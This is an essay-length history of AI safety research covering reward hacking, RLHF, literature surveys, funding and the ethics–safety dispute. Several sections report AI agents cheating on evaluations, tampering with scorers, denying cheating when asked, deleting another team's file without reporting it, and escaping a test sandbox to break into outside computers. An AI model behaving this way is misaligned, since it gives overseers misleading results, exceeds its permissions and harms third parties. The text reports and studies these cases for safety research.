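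Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concentrated on goals that go wrong when a machine follows them literally. If its makers ask a superintelligence to make people smile, it may paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it may stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom added that the machine might understand what its makers had meant but would still pursue the goal as they had worded it. Nobody could test this claim in 2014 because no such machine existed.

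Amodei and colleagues kept the concern about the gap between what designers write and what they mean, but dropped the superintelligence. Their cleaning robot might make messes to earn reward for cleaning them up, like the vacuum cleaner in Russell's research priorities. Among the several general causes they proposed is that a robot can only judge whether an office is clean through imperfect sensors, so the designer has to reward what the sensors report. Another is Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A robot that cleans an office well may use a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. They also included tampering with the reward counter, which Omohundro had expected a capable machine to avoid, so the rewording changed the content of the worry as well as its scale.

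Within months, in December 2016, OpenAI described a real case involving a program it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles there, even as the boat crashed into others and caught fire. The boat never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent higher than human players on average. The program could not understand what a race was, so the case showed only that strong optimisation finds loopholes, not that a machine would understand its makers' wishes and disregard them, as Bostrom had imagined.

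By 2026 the systems were agents built on language models, which can read their instructions and explain what they are doing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. One of AISI's practical concerns is that a model that passes a hard test by exploiting a flaw in it may seem to have an ability it lacks.

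Cheating is hard to measure because human inspectors and AI judges both miss some of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting loopholes in a standard set of computing tasks, so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one. Amodei and colleagues had suggested such "trip wires" ten years earlier, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise one, avoid it and do harm somewhere less obvious.

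Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm launched in December 2026, compares how often twenty models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the firm runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, five times each. The firm counts a model as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

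OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Five runs of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so Astra cheated about once. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private ones to AI developers.

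Gray Swan lists reward hacking under "loss of control", which it counts as a catastrophic risk alongside chemical and biological weapons. The original worry has returned as the name of a category, but the failures the firm measures in that category include the deletion of a file.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, asked whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the plans in advance. Vaid gave the agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

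Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Only 4 per cent cheated when the file showed only honest work, but 94 per cent cheated when it showed an accepted cheat. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34 per cent) who saw the cheat in the file still cheated.

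A third of the team agents had cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in their instructions stating that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents did after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network included one persistent cheat. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

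The experiments are careful, but their rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in daily use, because the agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that the agents took the "accepted" label as permission, or that the file showed them a method that worked. Neither explanation closely resembles Omohundro's argument, in which a machine causes harm because it is so good at pursuing a fixed goal.

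An incident in July 2026 more closely resembled the chess robot. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline test environment and, in pursuit of a score, broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

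### What the new wording left out

Besides a badly stated goal, the argument for long-term risk requires a machine that resists correction and that people cannot stop. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the problem of switching an agent off only in passing, as "an interesting problem in its own right". In discussing tampering, they noted that an agent whose reward comes from a person may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person, but they did not develop the point or propose an experiment on it.

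In 2020, Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger, then at the University of Montreal, wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that no technical agenda they knew of discussed existential risk at length. Their list of earlier agendas included the most likely exceptions, among them *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Russell's research priorities and even a document from Yudkowsky's institute with "superintelligence" in its title.

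Besides the subject's association with science fiction, Critch and Krueger gave three reasons why AI researchers seldom discussed human extinction directly. Human survival involves so many people that no single researcher can easily take it as an objective. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do. And most research that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller, more concrete problems, so researchers justify it by those instead. Amodei and colleagues had done this, and Critch and Krueger called it "a feature, not a bug" because it let people with different concerns work together.

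A safety technique may work on present systems and fail on more capable ones, and people who have seen it work may then have what Critch and Krueger's ARCHES calls "a false sense of security". If an agent learns which loopholes its testers can detect and stops exploiting only those, its measured rate of cheating will fall while the original problem gets worse. A problem that researchers can test today is useful for studying long-term risk only if its solution also works on later machines, which experiments on today's machines cannot fully establish. Critch and Krueger therefore used a separate term, "existential safety", and examined how each of 29 research directions might help prevent human extinction and what harm it might do.

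Other critics thought that the 2016 list was too far removed from the present. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five problems with a real case each and looked for what the definitions missed. They concluded that engineers need to consider the people and organisations around a system as well as its objective and training data. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so their scheme had no category for a hospital that buys an unsuitable program or a company that ignores complaints about one.

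### How "alignment" became product work

Scalable oversight had the largest commercial consequences of the five problems. Paul Christiano, another of the six, had written about it in informal essays, one of which Amodei and colleagues acknowledged as a source. In 2017 Christiano published a method for training a program on human judgements when nobody can write down the objective. His five co-authors included Amodei and Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had lectured to 50 transhumanists about machine superintelligence in 2009. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which a simulated robot did better. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

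OpenAI applied the method to language models. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer x a score r(x). The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give 50 per cent and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty if they differ too much from those it gave before this step.

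In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained in this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI described the work as aligning language models and used the same approach for ChatGPT, released that November. From then on, a company that wanted to sell a chatbot needed staff who could do alignment, whatever those staff thought about the risk of human extinction. Much of their work was making the product follow instructions, refuse certain requests and stay polite.

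The method addressed part of the original problem by replacing a written objective with people's judgements. But the reward model only approximates those judgements, and a program can exploit the difference. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Vaid mentions a later example, in which training language models to produce what evaluators like made them tend to agree with their users' views. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that human feedback is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. That advantage disappears when a system's work is too difficult for people to judge. People who worried about superintelligence were most concerned about this case, and chatbots could succeed commercially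 without anybody solving it.

### How much safety research is about extreme risk

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh surveyed the resulting literature in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched the Web of Science and Scopus databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then removed papers that were off-topic, too specialised or not motivated by a need for safe AI, which left 383.

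The review sorted the papers it covered into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example programs that misclassify images because some training labels were wrong. Papers on monitoring AI systems came next. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained much of what Omohundro and Bostrom had written about, such as agents that modify themselves, tamper with their rewards or resist correction. Some papers in that group discussed existential risk directly and offered theoretical arguments. The review also found that the number of publications had grown since 2016.

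Peer-reviewed safety research is therefore mostly about topics other than extreme risk, though the figures probably understate interest in it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out web forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of that discussion takes place. Their search also favoured work on noisy data, because "robust" is a common word in statistics. Rewriting long-term worries as technical problems makes such counts harder to interpret, since a paper about reward hacking in a video game will appear in the review under a technical heading whether its author fears extinction or only wants better video-game players. The review's prominent examples of safety work include training language models on human feedback, which has attracted people with both motives.

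Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted a broader understanding of AI safety because they thought a narrow one drives away people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a similar conclusion by distinguishing the definition people in a field would give from the one they apply in practice. Most safety researchers would probably say that their field covers every kind of harm from AI. In practice, according to the paper, many treat it as the study of catastrophic risks from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering, and leave work on bias or privacy at the margins. The choice of definition affects which researchers read each other's papers and whom governments consult as experts.

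Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend placing AI safety within the engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that idea helps make the field too narrow. Engineers are good at preventing systems from failing, but some harms, such as mass surveillance, come from systems that work as their owners intend. However, if the definition of AI safety covers every harm, people who want to discuss the loss of human control in particular need another name for it, which is presumably why Critch and Krueger coined one.

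### Whether the ideas came in without their authors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly fits the pattern of phrenology, in which physiologists took up some of the ideas while Combe remained an outsider. Its related-work section listed Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky's, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under the heading "Futurist Community". Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with studying several of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and contrasted this with their own empirical work on modern machine learning. The description was accurate, but the heading used the 2009 panel's word, "futurist", for people whose questions the paper was taking over.

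"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from six researchers with ties to the people who had first raised long-term risks. One of the six, Paul Christiano, had written a paper on logic with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013. Many others moved from the early institutes into ordinary research posts. Andrew Critch worked at MIRI before joining Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Jan Leike went from Nick Bostrom's institute to DeepMind, and later led alignment research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic. The analogy with phrenology fails on this point, because no comparable group of phrenologists took up posts in Edinburgh's anatomy department.

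Most of the newcomers had trained in mathematics or computer science, and they published work that machine learning researchers could evaluate by their usual standards. The field seems to have selected them more for their methods than for their beliefs, since several continued to say that AI might cause a catastrophe. The founders of the early institutes fared differently. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after years of what the institute described as administrative difficulties with the philosophy faculty. Yudkowsky never took a post in a university or a major laboratory, and stayed at the institute he had co-founded. His absence is weaker evidence of exclusion than Combe's, since Combe had applied for a chair at Edinburgh and the university had turned him down.

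## How funders made room for the subject

The researchers who moved from the early institutes into ordinary posts needed somebody to pay their salaries. When a donor or agency offers grants for a new subject, professors can hire doctoral students to work on it. The students publish papers, and within a few years some of them are reviewing papers and supervising students themselves. Grants also make the subject less risky to enter, because universities value the income, and a head of department who finds the topic odd may still welcome the money. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that funding bodies also reinforce the boundaries between disciplines and influence who counts as an expert.

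Funding can do all this without changing anyone's mind about the risk, as the newcomers to nanotechnology showed. So it matters whether the money comes from a few outside donors or from the regular budgets of science agencies.

### Musk's donation and the first grants

Within two weeks after the 2015 open letter, Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Musk said he was donating because "all these leading AI researchers" were saying that AI safety was important.

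Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants. That July the Future of Life Institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives the total as $6.5 million. The winners included Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Manuela Veloso, a past president. Another winner, Francesca Rossi, headed IJCAI, which runs a large international AI conference. She said that the programme filled a gap in international funding.

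People from the early institutes won grants too. Benja Fallenstein of Yudkowsky's institute received one for work on superintelligent systems, and Nick Bostrom received the largest, $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the money would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Oxford closed the institute nine years later, so even a large grant that could create university posts did not guarantee the university's lasting support.

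Many of the projects had little to do with superintelligence. Veloso's was about AI systems that explain their decisions, and others concerned employment or autonomous weapons. Researchers evidently did not have to share the donor's fears to accept the money. Dietterich, who thought the risk of losing control of AI was very small, proposed to study how a system can act cautiously when it encounters something its designers never anticipated.

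The programme also supported people who later became important to the subject. Vincent Conitzer won a grant to build moral judgement into AI systems, and Stuart Russell won one for work on learning human values. Ten years later the two led the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report. Russell would surely have pursued the subject anyway, but the grant may have drawn Conitzer into it.

### The donor that stayed

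Open Philanthropy, which had just made AI risk a priority, became the second donor to Musk's programme, adding $1,186,000. It had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the programme's grants were the first on the subject explicitly meant for mainstream academics, so it was important that applicants feel their time had been well spent.

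Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds, perhaps because the proposals were long and the budgets small. Deep learning, by then the most active part of AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Many projects received an average of about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy later noted was less than the expected cost of one graduate student.

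In the same follow-up, written a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy listed 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, including Jacob Steinhardt's 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning. Open Philanthropy believed that the programme had increased the "perceived legitimacy and necessity" of safety research, but was unsure by how much. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the programme and since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy found nine others promising. It also guessed that eight grants had gone to people who might well have done similar work anyway. These recipients belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The modest results are more believable because Dewey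 was partly assessing his own work.

Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that academics would relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it. Any attempt to use funding to establish a subject in a field has this weakness, which also makes the 43 papers hard to interpret.

Its later grants were much larger and aimed more directly at posts and careers.

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
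|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2018–2022 | Fellowships for 40 doctoral students | about $8.7 million |
| 2021 | Renewal for the Berkeley centre | $11,955,246 over five years |

Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It described Russell as more focused on the risk than any mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he would not have planned a new centre without substantial further money. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, was one of his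 collaborators there. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records the renewal, which was for research and student training.

The fellowships paid for doctoral study at ordinary universities. Open Philanthropy chose the first seven students, in 2018, from more than 180 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects "a central focus of their research". By 2021 there were 397 applicants for what became four places, according to Open Philanthropy. The doubling shows that many students were by then willing to be associated with the subject, at least in return for several years of funding. It doesn't show how many would have chosen the subject without the money, and the number of machine learning students was also growing quickly in those years.

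The grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, was larger than all the others in the table combined, and it gave Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the benefits to come mainly from this partnership. It wanted a leading laboratory to raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk and offer better careers to people interested in it. If the best machine learning researchers admired OpenAI, a safety job there would carry more prestige than one at a small institute.

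Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figure was about a third of its total giving that year, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at just over $1 billion.

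The largest of these grants is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Both are independent organisations, not university departments. Coefficient Giving is also paying the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The donors had looked for academics who would accept small grants in 2015, but by 2026 they were mostly building their own organisations.

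### Two American documents of October 2016

In the same month, the US government published two documents on AI that gave different amounts of attention to long-term risk. The better known was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report. It described the intelligence explosion and a "dystopian vision" in which people lose control of machines or die out. The council judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that machines with general human abilities were at least decades away.

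The council's wording resembles the 2009 panel's. It linked the fear to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and it linked the hope of helpful, safely designed machines to "many researchers". By then Russell, Selman and hundreds of other AI researchers had signed the open letter, and some of them held both the fear and the hope.

But the council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for the speculative risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and to pay for research on longer-term capabilities. This argument is sound if the lessons from present systems carry over to much more capable ones, as Amodei and colleagues had assumed that summer. It is much weaker if the danger calls for something that present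 problems would never justify, such as a limit on how capable AI systems may be.

The companion document "received less press", as the Computing Research Association (2016) observed. This was National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which set priorities for federally funded research. Its strategy on safety and security included a short passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The passage raised the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software substantially rewrites itself, and called for four kinds of research:

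- systems that monitor themselves to check that their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for a system to infer what its users value
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

These could have come from Omohundro or Yudkowsky. The plan's footnotes cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research priorities paper by Russell and his co-authors, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI.

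The two documents are consistent, because a risk can be too remote to affect regulation and still deserve research. Together they gave long-term risk a small place on the government's research agenda and hardly any in its policy. The research plan was long but gave the subject only one paragraph, and listing a topic there did not fund it.

### Public money with a donor's help

Russell had already influenced American public funding somewhat. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, contacted him partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language like the Future of Life Institute's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over these calls than it had expected.

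In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced a dedicated programme for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. NSF's notice for applicants (2023) listed the failures that developers must prevent. Most were familiar, such as crashes and wrong predictions, but one, "competently achieving unintended objectives", was the old worry about badly stated goals.

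That autumn NSF announced the programme's first awards, worth $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $5 million grant to the agency for the programme, nearly half that amount, so the programme was only partly a sign that mainstream research had absorbed long-term risk concerns. NSF contributed its name and money of its own, and researchers could put an NSF grant on their records, which counts for more in most departments than money from a private donor. But nobody can tell whether the agency would have run the programme without Open Philanthropy. NSF took a second round of proposals in January 2024 and has since archived the call.

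The British government committed public money on a larger scale, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million. The institute was still testing leading models for cheating and other misbehaviour late in 2026.

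A British government department employs researchers to study loss of control, which is much better evidence of the subject's legitimacy than a paragraph in a plan. But part of the money for outside research comes from companies whose products the institute tests. Irving was the institute's chief scientist before he took charge of Resolution, which has a grant from Coefficient Giving several times the size of the Alignment Project.

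### Companies as employers and donors

Once alignment had become part of making chatbots, AI companies could offer salaries and computing power that no university could match, but they had less reason to spend on problems that would not affect a product for years. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent systems over the next four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the computing power companies use for training has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the 2027 amount. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

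Wealth from AI companies is also becoming a source of grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors with rough estimates of their giving, forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. The foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its AI safety interests include biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models, so only part of the money will go to research on loss of control.

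Anthropic's founders may give far more. All seven have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and before the company went public, Forbes estimated that each owned just over 1.8 per cent of it. The pledges would amount to roughly a tenth of the company, which investors valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. The share price has swung widely since, and the founders may choose other causes, but one per cent of the pledged shares would be worth more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Many safety researchers could soon depend on funding from people whose wealth comes from a company whose models those researchers have to judge.

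### How large the field is

In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University produced the best available estimate of safety's share of AI research, about 2 per cent of articles published between 2017 and 2022. The observatory used software to classify the articles under a broad definition of safety, so the share about loss of control must be smaller. Like other counts of papers, the estimate omits work on web forums and inside companies. The articles it covers also predate most of the recent growth in funding.

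Nobody has a comparable figure for spending, since the leading companies do not publish what they spend on safety and would probably disagree about what to include. Donations are easier to add up. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some money is counted twice because donors give to each other. The bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the funder's own total is $351 million, which may cover a slightly different set of grants.

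On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of the donated money in 2025 and will supply somewhat more than half in 2026. Private giving to the subject has grown greatly, but one organisation, funded mostly by one couple, still decides where most of it goes.

### The charge that donors manufactured the field

Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" seven years before ChatGPT. Some critics agree that the donors were important but find their influence troubling. The fullest study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that shares moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. Its members spread their ideas through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

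Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Donors have also run prize competitions themselves. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave a $75,000 prize in a contest for essays that might change its views about AI. When someone suggested that outside judges would make the contest more credible, an organiser agreed that groupthink was a concern and admitted that the staff might miss an excellent point from people with a very different worldview.

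All these activities need money. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose Future Fund paid for many of the community's projects in 2022. The fund dissolved within the year, when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Wang draws on their study to argue that the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking on AI.

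If the critics are right, the field's growth is poor evidence that the risk is real. In their account, a few wealthy people become convinced of a danger and pay for the advice that draws students in, the fellowships that train them and the organisations that employ them. The former students then review each other's work and advise the donors on the next grants. Hundreds of specialists come to agree, partly because the donors chose people who were already interested.

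Open Philanthropy's own disclosures give this some support. One applicant to the 2015 programme was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, and the director of Yudkowsky's institute shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and lived in the same house as Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Such ties were hard to avoid in a field of perhaps a few dozen people, but they meant that the people who judged the work were seldom independent of those who did it.

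Defenders reply that a neglected subject needs money from outside. A science agency asks established researchers to review proposals, and in 2014 hardly any of them worked on long-term risk. Coefficient Giving also argues that competition leads companies to spend too little on safety, because a company gains at once from making AI more capable, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. As a funder, Coefficient Giving has reason to favour this argument, but it is standard economics and applies to present harms as well as to extinction.

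Mainstream AI also has patrons. The White House report of 2016 noted that federal money had been the main support for American AI research for most of its history, and listed DARPA first among the agencies responsible. The field shrank when those agencies lost patience in the 1970s. More recently the patrons have been companies. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If so, a donor with other interests might widen the range of questions that researchers can ask. The comparison shows only that AI safety is not unusual in having patrons, not that either set of patrons is harmless.

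Scientists had raised the subject decades before donors funded it, and Musk gave his money after established researchers had signed the letter, which suggests that donors did not invent the subject. They did greatly increase the number of people working on it, and they influenced who those people were and which methods they used. The number of safety researchers is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but their arguments and experiments can be judged regardless of who paid for them.

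Other people have to do that judging, however, and donors can make it more or less likely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building a separate intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for one of those strengths, independent checking, in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Because one person coded only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also did not code ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, and they might do no better.

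Navaie proposes standards that funders could apply, including independent verification. Coefficient Giving, meanwhile, has sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the first grant for Tsimerman's institute took 12 days. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because AI may transform the world within a few years. That is a good reason for speed if the forecast is right, but it also means that the donor's own view of the risk determines how much checking the research receives.

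## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

In 2016, while Amodei and colleagues were looking for long-term problems in present-day programs, others were documenting harm that such programs had already done. That May, the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. Research on harms like this became the core of AI ethics. Ethics and safety researchers could have been allies, since both thought that companies released AI systems carelessly, but a boundary formed between them just as the one between AI research and long-term risk was weakening.

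### Separate conferences

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, was an early critic of the attention given to superintelligence. In June 2016 she wrote in The New York Times that the loudest voices on the subject were affluent white men, for whom an intelligent machine might well seem the biggest threat, while other people already suffered from biased systems. That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the later dispute to such concerns and cites the *Nature* article. Crawford and Calo's complaint was similar to one Ng had made earlier, but they made it on behalf of people harmed by AI rather than people who build it.

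Fairness researchers had met at small workshops since 2014. In February 2018 they held the first conference in the series now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). There, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented tests of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Much of the work at FAccT examined real products and the institutions that used them, while early safety research tended to use experiments in simulated worlds.

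In the same month, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery launched a broader conference called AI, Ethics, and Society. Its first programme chairs included Huw Price of the Cambridge existential-risk centre and Francesca Rossi, so "ethics" could still include long-term risk at that point. AAAI (2026) published the proceedings of the conference's ninth meeting in October.

Crawford's objection spread well beyond computer science. A humanities scholar said in an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books contained wonderful stories, but that the greatest risk is not necessarily the one that is easiest to tell stories about.

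### The reply to the pause letter

The dispute became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a paper that Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had presented at FAccT in 2021. They called large language models "stochastic parrots" because the models stitch together likely sequences of words without regard to meaning. They also warned about the models' energy use and the prejudices in the internet text used to train them. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethics team, and both lost their jobs in the dispute over the paper. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

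The four did not welcome the citation. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They attributed AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations" in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. The letter's signatories and its critics thus supported some of the same measures for different reasons.

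### Attention and money

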